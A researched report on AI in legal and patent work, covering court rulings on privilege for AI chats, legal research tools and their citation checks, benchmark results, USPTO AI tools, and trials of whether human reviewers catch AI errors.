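Bradley Heppner, a businessman charged with fraud, had used Claude to produce about 31 documents on his possible defense, which the FBI seized when it arrested him. Rakoff rejected privilege because Claude is not a lawyer, the chats were not confidential, and Heppner had not used Claude to get legal advice. He thought the last point was perhaps a closer call, since Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude to talk to them. But they had not told him to use it, so Rakoff asked only whether Heppner had wanted legal advice from Claude itself, which disclaims giving any. On confidentiality,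 Rakoff relied on Anthropic's privacy policy of 19 February 2025, which allowed the company to train on users' chats and disclose them to third parties. He rejected work-product protection because Heppner had acted without his lawyers' direction and the documents did not reflect their strategy. Heppner also lost any privilege over information from his lawyers when he typed it into Claude.

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and argue that on its logic a defendant who used an AI translator would also lose privilege. NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the result on privilege and treats the model as a party to the conversation. According to Charlotin's summary in *AI Discovery*, the judge in *Warner* took the opposite view and called AI programs "tools, not persons".

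Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists several issues that Heppner's case leaves undecided: a lawyer's own use of AI, use at a lawyer's direction, non-public tools, and other providers' privacy policies.

 

A firm whose lawyers use a closed tool is therefore in a better position than Heppner was. Because Rakoff's reasoning relied on a policy from a specific date, the firm should store the tool's terms along with its version.

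Whether the user had a lawyer explains part of the split. Proskauer's *Michigan Federal Court Protects AI Assisted Litigation Work Product* reports that the defendants in *Warner* demanded everything about the plaintiff's use of AI and received none of it. She was representing herself, so her prompts reflected the thinking of the person running the case. National Law Review's *Powerful Tool, but Not an Attorney* reports that a Massachusetts judge distinguished *Warner* on that ground in *Shealy*. Shealy had a lawyer but asked his romantic partner to put the documents into ChatGPT without consulting that lawyer.

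Expert witnesses have to disclose the facts and data they considered. In *Villanueva*, a magistrate judge ordered an expert to produce his whole 40-page ChatGPT history. National Law Review's *An Expert’s AI History Is Not an Open Book* reports that the district judge narrowed the order to ChatGPT's summaries of earlier cases, which the other side could search for invented quotations. The expert's questions stayed private because they revealed his thinking. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Experts AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) reports the contrary ruling from May, which treated an expert's prompts as part of the disclosed method. Until higher courts settle the point, experts should write prompts assuming the other side may read them.

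In the UK, the Upper Tribunal remarked in November 2025 that putting client letters into an open tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain and waives privilege. It had no such concern about closed tools. "Public domain" is imprecise, since a private chat isn't normally published on the internet, but a British lawyer would be unwise to rely on that objection.

A patentability or freedom-to-operate opinion often predates any dispute, so its log may not count as work product and would then need attorney-client privilege to protect it. Suppose a kettle maker's engineer asks a public chatbot about a rival's patent on the switch, and it answers "high risk". On Rakoff's reasoning the chat isn't privileged, and the rival could use it to show that the kettle maker knew of the patent. Similarly, if a log of opened sources shows that a patent attorney read leaflet 140, she can hardly claim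 she didn't know about it when she left it off the list for the examiner.

### Keeping everything or keeping less

The case for full logs is that nobody can reconstruct them later. A judge may want an explanation months after the filing, when memories have faded and running the analysis again may give a different answer. Full logs also help a firm trace faults. If a search tool has been leaving out one court's decisions, the firm can find every memo that relied on the tool.

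But opponents may ask for stored prompts, and thieves may steal them. A lawyer who expects others to read the log may also stop asking the model useful questions, such as which of the client's arguments is weakest. Katten warns that relying on AI output in a filing may waive protection for the related prompts. And if nobody has time to read the whole log, reviewers may miss the few entries that matter.

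An AI provider may still have a record after a firm deletes its own copy. In May 2025 a judge hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered the company to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. The law firm Anderson Kill reports that the court later made OpenAI give the publishers suing it a sample of ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed. The sample excluded deleted chats and chats from Enterprise accounts, so the type of account a firm buys can affect whether its records are disclosed as much as its own deletion policy does.

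The rulings suggest keeping two files. One would hold the name of the tool, the list of documents supplied, and the checks on each citation, with the version and the checker's name. Courts have ordered people to disclose the tool's name in *Morgan*, the method of checking in *Whiting*, and the case material shared with ChatGPT in *Tate Group*, as Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs from Discovery* explains. A firm should write this file so that a judge could read it without learning the firm's strategy.

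The other file would hold the prompts, drafts, retrieved passages and reasons for edits, in a closed tool and under a lawyer's direction. Its protection is stronger but not certain. A firm can reasonably delete it on a fixed schedule once the work is finished and any professional retention period has passed. Deletion has to stop as soon as the firm or its client should expect a lawsuit to which the file is relevant, because a duty to preserve evidence then applies and a court can penalize the loss. For a freedom-to-operate opinion, that may be when a competitor's first letter arrives.

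## What do current legal and patent tools give the reviewer?

Several commercial tools now produce parts of the record that courts have been asking lawyers for. They link statements to sources, show how later courts have treated a case and store notes on how staff dealt with each warning. Vendors explain what these features are for but seldom report how often they work. Outside tests have mostly measured whether the tools' answers are right, rather than how well these features work.

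### Two research services and a citation report

Thomson Reuters sells CoCounsel Legal, an assistant that does research in its Westlaw database. *If You Can’t Verify It, You Can’t Sign It* (Colbert, 2026) gives the company's account of the product. The lawyer can watch the research steps as they happen and refine the question along the way. KeyCite, the company's citator, flags partly overruled cases and statutes that face amendment. A "citation ledger" tracks every source the AI draws on and confirms that the AI read it. A Verify function, added in February 2026, shows every assertion in a research report beside the relevant source passages. Another tool checks whole briefs, including an opponent's, for misstatements of law.

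In the same month, LexisNexis replaced Lexis+ AI with a product called Lexis+ with Protégé. LawSites (2026), a legal technology news site, describes an expansion of Protégé announced in May. Protégé shows a plan before it starts a multi-step task. Lawyers can upload up to 100,000 documents to a workspace, and the answers link to the exact passage, spreadsheet row or timestamp. A new feature, Shepard's Verify, flags citations that it can't match to LexisNexis's sources.

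Clearbrief is a Microsoft Word add-in that checks a draft's citations to evidence as well as to law. LawSites (2025) reports that Clearbrief's Cite Check Report, launched in December 2025, flags missing sources, formatting errors and sentences that the cited source doesn't seem to support. The reviewer can note why they ignored a warning, and the partner who signs gets a PDF showing how associates and paralegals handled each warning.

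| According to the makers | CoCounsel Legal | Lexis+ with Protégé | Clearbrief report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked passages | Each assertion beside its source passages | Links into uploaded files | A link for each citation |
| Citator | KeyCite | Shepard's | Not among the listed checks |
| Log | Sources the AI read | Audit trails in shared workrooms | How staff resolved each warning |
| Export | Not described | Word, Excel, PowerPoint, PDF | PDF for the case file |
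| Stated limit | The lawyer must still verify | Shepard's Verify confirms that an authority exists | Some cases need a manual upload |

In CoCounsel's ledger, "read" means that the software processed the source, not that a person checked it. For the *Heppner* log entry, the ledger would supply the retrieved passages but would not show whether Amara Cole had read pages 1 to 12.

LexisNexis advises lawyers to demand more from a platform than it claims for Shepard's Verify. Its article *AI Traceability and Verification* (2026) recommends choosing a platform that checks whether a case exists, is accurately characterized and remains good law. LexisNexis describes Shepard's Verify as confirming that an authority "exists and is retrievable", and LawSites infers that the feature can't check whether the authority supports the point. An existence check would have missed most of the defects in the *Lexos*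 brief. The article also recommends asking whether a platform signals when its sources are weak, but its closing description of Protégé mentions the LexisNexis collection and Shepard's without mentioning such a signal.

Clearbrief does claim to test support. It says its semantic score measures how closely a sentence maps to the language on the cited page. It also advertises that its checker "cannot hallucinate" because it doesn't use generative AI. But such a checker can still score a sentence wrongly. For example, a measure of closeness might give a high score to the café's clause 19 with the "not" left out. Clearbrief's claims don't establish whether its score would reveal that error.

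McMullan, Rapoport and Askeroth (2025) reviewed Clearbrief for a State Bar of Nevada task force, rated it "Good" and recommended it with minor reservations. But their *Clearbrief Review* dates from February 2025, ten months before the Cite Check Report came out.

The cheaper checkers differ mainly in what they check. Black's *Fighting Hallucinations* lists BrentWorks CiteSentinel, which only confirms that cases are valid and starts at $19.99 per document, and BriefCatch RealityCheck, which is also supposed to find misquotations and misstated holdings. LawDroid CiteCheck AI compares citations with public databases such as CourtListener. CourtListener has gaps, so a tool that relied on it alone would wrongly flag many valid citations. Black sensibly advises buyers to ask which case law databases a checker uses.

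Thomson Reuters has rebuilt CoCounsel and calls it "fiduciary-grade". According to the law firm Steptoe, the company's definition requires every citation to link to a source that the lawyer can open and read. A fiduciary is normally a person with a legal duty to act in someone else's interest, and the label doesn't transfer that duty to the software. Above the Law (2026) advises lawyers to keep verifying the output.

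### Law-firm platforms and the AI laboratories

Harvey and Legora sell general AI platforms to law firms. At a Stanford conference in April 2026, Harvey's co-founder Gabe Pereyra said that no model is right every time and that the rules on legal advice make a human responsible. Broadband Breakfast's *Legal Tech Valuations Surge In 2026 Because of AI* (2026) also quotes Legora's chief executive, Max Junestrand, as saying that a coding error shows up at once, while a legal error may stay hidden until somebody sues the client.

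Harvey's published legal benchmark, LAB, shows that models still leave most tasks incomplete. *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB* (Baruo, 2026) describes over 1,200 tasks from 24 practice areas, graded against 75,000 criteria. A task counts as complete only if it meets every criterion. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that the best score rose from about 7% in May to 25% in October. It also cites an independent run in which the best plain model met about 83% of the individual criteria.

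The gap between those two kinds of score matters to a reviewer because a system can meet nearly every criterion and still fail most tasks. The average task has about 62 criteria. A system that met each with 98% probability, independently of the others, would complete only about 29% of its tasks (0.98⁶²). Even the best system in October failed at least one criterion in three out of four tasks. A partner reading the memo would have to find those failures without the graders' list of criteria.

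The AI laboratories sell to lawyers directly and also supply the other companies. Artificial Lawyer's *Next Gen CoCounsel To Offer ‘Fiduciary-Grade’ Legal AI* (2026) reports that much of the new CoCounsel runs on Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. Protégé also includes Anthropic-powered skills, alongside models from other companies. If a lawyer checks a CoCounsel answer in Protégé and the two agree, the agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks, because their models could share a mistake even though they search different databases.

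Anthropic's own Claude for Word took part in a blind comparison in April 2026. Three lawyers scored reviews of 19 contracts by Claude, by the contract tool Ivo and by a lawyer from a large US firm. Ivo (2026), which announced the result, gives averages out of 10:

| Reviewer | Score | Time per contract |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 4.56 | About 32 minutes |
| Ivo | 4.52 | 2 minutes 45 seconds |
| Claude for Word, with Opus 4.6 | 3.50 | 4 minutes 53 seconds |

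Ivo presents this as near-parity with the human lawyer. Nineteen contracts are too few to distinguish 4.56 from 4.52. All three scores are also below the middle of the scale, so matching this lawyer doesn't mean a contract is ready to sign. The judges scored issue spotting, precise edits, formatting, judgment and comments, but not how easily a reviewer could trace an edit to its basis in the playbook (the client's written negotiating positions).

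Percipient (2026), a legal services company, had lawyers grade models from Anthropic, OpenAI and four other developers without knowing which was which. Nine of ten model versions scored within eight points of one another on document review, but the spread reached 37 points on insurance coverage analysis. A firm that has tested a model only on document review has therefore learned little about how well it analyzes insurance coverage.

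### What the US patent office uses

Since at least 2022, patent examiners have had an AI tool called Similarity Search, which finds related documents from the text of an application's description, so they don't depend on keywords alone. Slides from the USPTO show another search function, "More like this document", and describe a current or planned use of AI in which software would turn an examiner's notes on the prior art and other objections into a complete office action. The analysis would start with the examiner, who would then have to check that the longer text still matches the notes.

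From October 2025 the office also ran ASAP!, a pilot for applicants. Before examination began, the software searched US and foreign patent documents and sent the applicant a notice listing up to ten of them in ranked order. It could not have found the baby bottle leaflet in the vacuum cup example, since a leaflet is not a patent document. According to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026), the notice was not an office action and needed no reply. The applicant was the first person to review the results and could amend the claims, defer examination or give up the application. An examiner still had to decide patentability afterwards.

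The director, John Squires, told Congress in March 2026 that the tool offered "quicker pathways to allowance" (Nixon Peabody, 2026). One patent attorney told IPWatchdog's readers that, of the ten documents in the notice, three were "at best tangentially relevant" and the other seven "missed the mark by miles". That is a single application, and unhappy users are more likely to comment. Few people used the pilot, even though the office had waived the $450 fee. By mid-April it had received 169 petitions for 3,200 places and granted 76.

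The USPTO (2026) extended the pilot to 1 June to learn more about how well it worked. The pilot has since closed, and OBWB's *AI Use at the USPTO* notes that little information about it has appeared.

Class ACT, launched in March 2026, handles trademark applications. According to Snell & Wilmer, it outputs the international class of goods or services, a code for any design, a "pseudo mark" (an alternative spelling that helps people search) and a suggested description of the mark. The USPTO (2026) advertises that the tool cuts preparation time from five months to five minutes. The tool had analyzed 250,000 applications by the time the USPTO published *Head of the class*.

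IPWatchdog reports that examining attorneys review Class ACT's output before it takes effect. It contrasts the tool's successful rollout with the pilot's and attributes the difference to the task, because classification has defined inputs and results that a person can verify. That explanation seems right, though the published figures measure speed and volume, not accuracy. Examiners use design codes to find marks, so a wrong code could later cause an examiner to miss the older mark when searching for conflicts with a new application.

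### Tests of research products

Magesh and colleagues ran the best-known test of commercial research tools in 2024 and published it in a journal the following year. They preregistered the test, fixing the method before collecting results. Their main contribution was to judge whether an answer was correct separately from whether it was grounded (supported by its cited sources). They counted an answer that failed on either point as a hallucination, which gave hallucination rates of 17% to 33%.

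*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues for also checking whether the authority counts in the relevant jurisdiction, on the relevant date and at that stage of the case. A passage that fully supports the sentence would still fail if it came from the wrong state.

The 2024 rates are for products that both companies have since replaced or rebuilt, but users still trust the new ones too much. *Commit or Abstain?* mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which the person responsible for the filings admitted that some of the legal points in them came from Westlaw's AI and had not been checked.

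Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, ran its first comparison of legal AI tools with human lawyers in February 2025. The comparison covered seven tasks, such as summarizing documents and redlining (marking up a contract), and four tools: Harvey, CoCounsel, vLex's Vincent AI and Vecflow's Oliver. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025), an outside legal services company supplied the lawyers, and an automated system graded the work. Harvey came first and CoCounsel second. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* adds that the lawyers beat the tools at redlining and at research in US company filings.

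The second comparison, Vals AI's *VLAIR* on legal research, used 200 US questions that law firms had written. Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT answered them in July 2025, and so did lawyers working without generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer blind, using

score = 0.5 · accuracy + 0.4 · authoritativeness + 0.1 · appropriateness

Authoritativeness measures the quality of the cited sources, and appropriateness measures how ready the answer is to share. The four products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT matched the specialist tools on accuracy, at 80%, but scored six points lower on authoritativeness. All participants except ChatGPT did much worse on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction.

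A high score in this test doesn't mean an answer was easy to check. An answer that was entirely correct and well presented but had worthless sources would still score 60%. To keep the grading blind, Vals AI removed links to the vendors' proprietary sources, so graders never tried the feature a reviewer would use most. It also didn't test any of the products' built-in workflows.

The largest vendors are also missing from the benchmark. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis didn't take part, and vLex withdrew before publication, according to Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*. Lexis+ AI had already dropped out of the first comparison. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before it publishes, so the published scores probably overstate how well the market as a whole performs. Vals AI also has a customer relationship with at least one participant.

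In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested the two market leaders without needing them to volunteer. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law across the US states, such as whether a state may deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits. Their answer key was a survey that government lawyers take six months to compile. They also ran STARA, a research system that some of them had helped to build.

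| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Half of Westlaw's "yes" answers were wrong. On the food stamp question, it cited Alaska provisions on child support and on recovering food stamps, neither of which allows the deduction. A reviewer who opened those links could catch the mistake. Opening links would not have helped much with Lexis+ AI, because it missed 71% of the states with the law in question, and an omitted state has no link. In a smaller check, half of its 24 answers changed when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty.

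The answer key also had mistakes. Afane and colleagues checked STARA's 181 apparent false alarms and found that the government lawyers had missed the law in 135 of them. Correcting for this raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. They didn't correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way, so the comparison somewhat favors STARA. However, in a sample of 47 apparent false alarms from Westlaw, only 5 were right. The researchers also had to shorten their questions to fit Westlaw's 300-character limit.

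Westlaw had produced 596 apparent false alarms, in long answers that mixed relevant and tangential sources, and the team lacked the resources to check them all. If a group of legal researchers couldn't do that, a lawyer with only an afternoon can't either. CRIV Blog (2026), written by law librarians, reports that Protégé now lets users choose which states to survey and gives clickable citations. The three-state result suggests that surveying fewer states may help.

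Most newer tests cover models instead of the products lawyers buy. On Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* (2026), updated in late October, Claude Fable 5.1 had the top model score, 75% on 262 expert-written questions. Thomson Reuters has had experienced attorneys grade CoCounsel on 50 complex tasks, but the tasks come from the company's own benchmark (Alexander, 2026, *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*).

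### Tested features and advertised ones

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds that legal AI products change faster than researchers evaluate them, and that the existing studies measure different things. Most of the features a reviewer would rely on have no published independent test.

| Feature | Offered in | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sources cited for an answer | CoCounsel, Protégé | Misgrounded citations in earlier products (Magesh and colleagues; Afane and colleagues) |
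| Check that a source exists | Protégé, Clearbrief | Tests of research systems, not of these products |
| Check that a source supports a statement | CoCounsel, Clearbrief | Tests of research systems, not of these products |
| Citator warnings within AI research | CoCounsel, Protégé | None known |
| Source ledger, audit trail or exported report | CoCounsel, Protégé, Clearbrief | None known |
| AI prior art search for applicants | US patent office | Comments from a few users |

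A buyer can confirm some of this in a demonstration, such as whether a link opens at the right page or whether the PDF names the person who resolved each warning. To find out how often the linked passage supports the sentence, the buyer needs to test the tool on questions with known answers, including some for which it should find nothing.

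## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, a US court can enter a default judgment, which lets the plaintiff win without a trial. In debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, defendants respond only 6% of the time. When they don't, nobody on the other side checks the creditor's papers for mistakes, so court staff have to. They receive as many as 30,000 requests a year and spend about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen requirements in a file of about 55 pages.

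Worledge and colleagues built their passage-first assistant for this work, and their trial of it is the most direct evidence on whether reviewers catch mistakes in an AI system's legal findings.

### What the court missed without AI

The researchers first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the judgment. They found that 4% had a major defect that should have prevented the judgment, such as a claim filed after the four-year deadline. In 10%, the amounts in the creditor's papers didn't match and the court should have awarded less. In 32%, the creditor should have had to correct its papers first. In a sample of 92 requests, six had major defects, and the court rejected none of the 92 for any reason the audit covered.

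The auditors were law students who took about 14 minutes per case, more than three times as long as court staff. Three of them judged each case, and the majority decided. Their answers are a good but imperfect standard. For example, individual auditors disagreed about the balance of the debt in 8% of cases.

### Sixty-six students, with and without the assistant

Sixty-six other law students then took part in a four-hour trial. After 80 minutes of training, which the researchers had designed with a court attorney, each student received 12 cases and had up to ten minutes per case to decide whether the creditor met each of seven requirements. One group, chosen at random, worked from the file and a checklist. The other also saw the assistant's recommendation on each requirement, a short explanation, and quotations linked to the highlighted page of the file.

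Aided students were right about 94% of the time and unaided students about 88%, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. Aided students also took 25.9% less time, about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49.

| Requirement | Unaided students right | Aided students right | Assistant alone right | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim filed within four years | 78% | 88% | 87% | 34% |
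| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% | 30% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 31% |
| Every later owner of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% | 30% |
| Request no higher than the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 24% |

The gains in accuracy are statistically significant only for the payment date, the balance and the address. A reviewer has to search many pages for these facts, and checking a date on a highlighted page takes less time than finding it. Tracing the owners of a debt takes more reasoning, and the 18% time saving on that task could be due to chance.

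The creditor had failed a requirement in only 89 of the 1,428 decisions in each group, so a reviewer who approved everything unread would also have scored 94%. The share of these failures that students caught is therefore more informative than their accuracy. The published figures imply that unaided students caught 67 of the 89 (75%) and aided students caught 75 (84%).

Six of the eight extra catches concern creditors who requested more than their complaint allowed. Worledge and colleagues attribute this increase to one or two cases, which fits the figures only if several students reviewed the same case. On the debtor's address, aided students found 12 of 19 defects, while unaided students found 13. The aided students were still more accurate overall on this item because they wrongly objected to about 9 valid addresses, compared with about 25 for the unaided group.

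Most of the gain in accuracy came from fewer wrongful objections of this kind. The court in the audit had the opposite problem, since it approved nearly everything. Worledge and colleagues suggest that the assistant might help court staff more than it helped their students, who readily rejected cases even without it. But staff in the habit of approving requests might also pass over the assistant's warnings.

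The students were new to this work and had more than twice the court's usual time per case. They also had a checklist, which isn't standard at the court and may have improved the unaided group's results. If time ran out, the website marked any unanswered requirement as satisfied, which would usually have been correct but would have hidden any defect the student hadn't reached. The time limit probably cut off few reviews, because unaided students needed about six minutes per case on average.

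The paper doesn't explain why it analyzes 204 reviews per group, when 66 students with 12 cases each should have produced nearly twice as many. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court, which should show whether staff become more or less careful as they get used to the assistant.

### Which of the assistant's mistakes got through

The assistant alone was wrong on about 7% of the requirements. Aided students caught most of these mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had judged correctly. This over-reliance occurred across the requirements, in a few cases each.

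The aided group was wrong on about 6% of requirements. If the students caught more than half of the assistant's mistakes, the ones they missed account for less than 4 of those 6 percentage points. The remaining 2 or 3 points must be cases where the assistant was right and a student overruled it. Overall, human review lowered the error rate by about one percentage point compared with the assistant alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

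For a court that has to keep a person in charge, the more relevant comparison is between review with and without the assistant, and the assistant clearly helped. But students using the assistant did only slightly better than the assistant alone, which matters to anyone who relies on human review to make an unreliable system safe. The students were well trained, the questions were short and the evidence was one click away, yet they still let some mistakes through.

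### Faster work and better work

In earlier trials, AI saved lawyers time more than it improved their work. Worledge and colleagues cite a trial by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) in which 59 law students used GPT-4 for drafting. The students worked much faster, but the quality of their drafts changed little.

The form of the help also matters. In *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), 206 law students read legal complaints, identified relevant text and judged each complaint's quality. Some saw AI highlighting in the text, some a one-sentence AI summary, some both and some neither. Highlighting cut the time they took by 30% without lowering any of the quality measures. The summary made no difference, and both together saved less time than highlighting alone. A likely reason is that a summary adds reading, while highlighting shows the reader where to look. Two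 of the four authors worked at Thomson Reuters.

Nielsen and colleagues also describe a 2021 study in which two legally trained employees checked AI summaries against the complaints. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the model cut their time from 148 to 83 seconds per document, but highlighting the words that also appeared in the summary saved no time. In interviews, the employees said the first kind of highlighting made them trust the summaries more. More trust helps if the summary is right, but it may also lead a reviewer to approve a bad summary sooner.

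Schwarcz, Cleveland and colleagues later had upper-level law students do legal tasks with no AI or with one of two newer systems, vLex's Vincent AI and OpenAI's o1-preview. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* quotes the researchers' claim that such tools can "consistently and significantly enhance the quality" of lawyers' work. Work done with o1-preview contained some hallucinations, whereas work done with Vincent AI had about as many as work done without AI.

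The hallucinations were counted in finished work, after students had a chance to correct the tool's mistakes, so the result for Vincent AI could mean either that it hallucinated little or that students removed its hallucinations. To measure how well reviewers catch errors, researchers have to know what the system got wrong before anyone corrected it, as Worledge and colleagues did.

### Working without the AI afterwards

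A reviewer has to understand the law behind a draft to question it. Four professors at the University of Minnesota expected AI to weaken that understanding and tested this in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues, 2026). About 100 upper-level law students worked on an unfamiliar area of property law. In Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a consultant who had commented on a draft of the paper describes the tasks.

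| Task | Time limit | Who used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Memo setting out a rule from five sources | 75 minutes | Half the students |
| Six multiple-choice questions, without the sources | 10 minutes | Nobody |
| Memo applying the rule to new facts | 60 minutes | Nobody |
| Revision of that second memo | 20 minutes | Everyone |

Students in the AI group used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first memo, with instructions to read the sources, check the model's summary against them and ask it follow-up questions. The trial therefore tested AI use with more checking than many of the lawyers in Charlotin's database did.

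According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, the AI group's first memos were 50% to 70% better than the others. Working without AI, the same students then also did better on the new facts, the opposite of what the professors had predicted. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz explains that this later advantage disappears after controlling for the quality of the first memo. He concludes that AI had helped the students understand the rule.

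The AI group may also have done better on the second memo because students could consult their first one, which gave that group better notes. Better notes would also make the advantage disappear after that adjustment, even if the students understood the rule no better. The multiple-choice questions test understanding more directly because students had no notes. On those questions, the paper reports only that AI did not reduce comprehension. That result is still evidence against the professors' original fear, at least over a single afternoon.

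Time pressure may also have held back the students without AI. In comments on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), a critic argued that 75 minutes was too short to absorb the material. A co-author of the study replied that the sources were only 12 pages long and that the control group had used 69 minutes on average. An average that close to the limit suggests that some students ran out of time.

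The revision task most closely resembles what a signatory does with an AI-edited draft. Weaker memos improved, but some of the strongest got worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with 20 minutes left deferred to the model's subtle changes to wording they had chosen carefully. A writer who knows what a sentence was meant to say can easily overlook a new ambiguity in it. Editing with Microsoft's Copilot did worse damage in *Green Building Initiative*, where it introduced invented citations.

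Some of the decline may be a statistical effect. A memo can get a top score partly through luck or a generous grader, and its next score will then tend to be lower however it is revised. Nobody revised without AI, so the trial has no comparison group to show how much of the decline this explains.

Schwarcz would like to repeat the work with practicing lawyers, but says paying about 100 of them for three hours is difficult. He expects senior lawyers to benefit more from AI because they are better at judging what is wrong with a draft.

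### Why an explanation can make review worse

Someone who reads only a fluent explanation may become more confident in a wrong answer. Worledge and colleagues cite experiments, including those by Bansal and colleagues (2021) and Kim and colleagues (2025), in which free-form explanations increased over-reliance. They also cite Fok and Weld (2024) and the same study by Kim and colleagues for the result that explanations can reduce over-reliance if they give people evidence to check the answer, instead of describing how the model reached it.

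A simple model shows how both results can arise. A reviewer has a reason to check a finding if

p · L > c

where p is the chance the reviewer gives to the finding being wrong, L is the cost of missing the mistake, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose a missed mistake would cost an hour of work and the reviewer thinks 5% of findings are wrong. Checking is then worth up to three minutes. If finding the relevant page takes ten minutes, the reviewer will skip the check, but with a link that opens the page in 30 seconds, the check is worthwhile.

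Now suppose a persuasive explanation convinces the reviewer that only 0.5% of findings are wrong, though the finding is no more likely to be right than before. Checking is now worth just 18 seconds, so the reviewer won't even follow the link.

The model also suggests that an unopened link can do harm. A sentence with three footnotes looks better supported than one with none, so footnotes may lower p in the same way as a fluent explanation. The Los Angeles assistant reduces this risk by printing the quotation beside its recommendation, which lets the reviewer see some of the evidence without clicking. The trial doesn't show how much the quotations helped, because it reports no group that saw recommendations without them.

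Evidence is also less useful if reading it doesn't settle the question. A reviewer can learn most of what they need to know about the date of last payment from a quotation that gives it. But no single quotation can show that a list of a debt's owners is complete, because the file may have no document for one of the sales. Both groups of students found only three of the six defects in the chain of ownership. Six defects are too few to prove anything, but the result is what one would expect if quotations help little when evidence is missing.

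### Judges who overrule the score

Researchers have long warned of automation bias, or over-reliance on automated advice. Judges use computer-generated risk scores in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. The scores estimate, for example, how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime if released. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on judges who receive these scores and found little sign of automation bias.

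In the first randomized field trial of such a score, which covered 1,891 cases, judges followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those in cases without a score. In Virginia, risk scores influenced sentencing judges less as the years passed. In one laboratory experiment, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, the advice made people more accurate, but they still did much worse than the algorithm alone, so they must have rejected much sound advice.

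Reviewers who overrule a score do not always correct an error. The Virginia judges were more lenient than the algorithm advised toward defendants who were employed or married, but they gave longer sentences to Black defendants. In a study of 62 judges, a minority did better than the algorithm, apparently because they gave weight to relevant details it lacked, such as a violent charge. Others jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial.

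These findings don't rule out over-reliance on AI drafts, because a judge has the case file and often the defendant in the room, and can form a view without the risk score. The judge may also care about punishment and deterrence, which the score doesn't measure. An AI-drafted memo gives a lawyer the question, the sources and the answer all at once, so a lawyer who hasn't researched the point has no independent view to compare it with. This explanation is an inference, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi excluded studies of document drafting and legal research.

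An average can also hide over-reliance. If a score causes ten mistakes and prevents ten others, the judges' error rate stays the same. The 70% agreement also doesn't show whether judges relied too much on the score, because they might have made many of the same decisions without it. Only a comparison with unaided decisions on the same cases can show over-reliance. The Los Angeles trial made that comparison and found some.

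Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite research in which people's responses to automated advice depended on their workload and way of thinking. A lawyer who carefully questions one memo may therefore accept a similar one when rushing to meet a filing deadline. Their review mostly covers the United States and was not systematic, so they present its conclusions as provisional.

### Errors that no link exposes

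All of these trials with law students limited what could go wrong. The Los Angeles assistant worked from a fixed list of requirements. The Minnesota students had five sources and instructions to use no others, so no other authority could change the answer. When a lawyer reviews a research memo, an authority missing from the memo could change its conclusion.

Suppose a graphic designer in Arden wants to join a competitor of her former employer, but her contract forbids it for a year. An AI drafts a memo on whether a year is too long. The memo quotes a decision that upheld the same period for a sales director, and concludes that she has to wait. Every link opens at the right passage, and every quotation is exact.

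The memo omits a later decision that refused to enforce a one-year ban against a junior employee who had no contact with clients. The designer also had no contact with clients, so that decision may well free her too. The later decision doesn't overrule the earlier one, so a citator might show no serious warning. As with section 21 in the earlier limitation memo, no citation in the memo leads to the missing decision.

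The memo may also address the wrong question. Its analysis of the ban's length assumes that the ban is part of the designer's contract. But she signed the ban two months after she started work and received nothing in return, and under Arden's law such a promise may not bind her. Both dates are in the file, but a reviewer who starts from the memo is likely to spend the available time on whether a year is reasonable, because all the linked passages are about that.

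Finally, the memo misses an issue because it never mentions the contract's separate confidentiality clause, which would still apply if the ban failed. The designer could then take the job but might break the contract by showing her new employer an unpublished design. This omission doesn't make any statement in the memo false.

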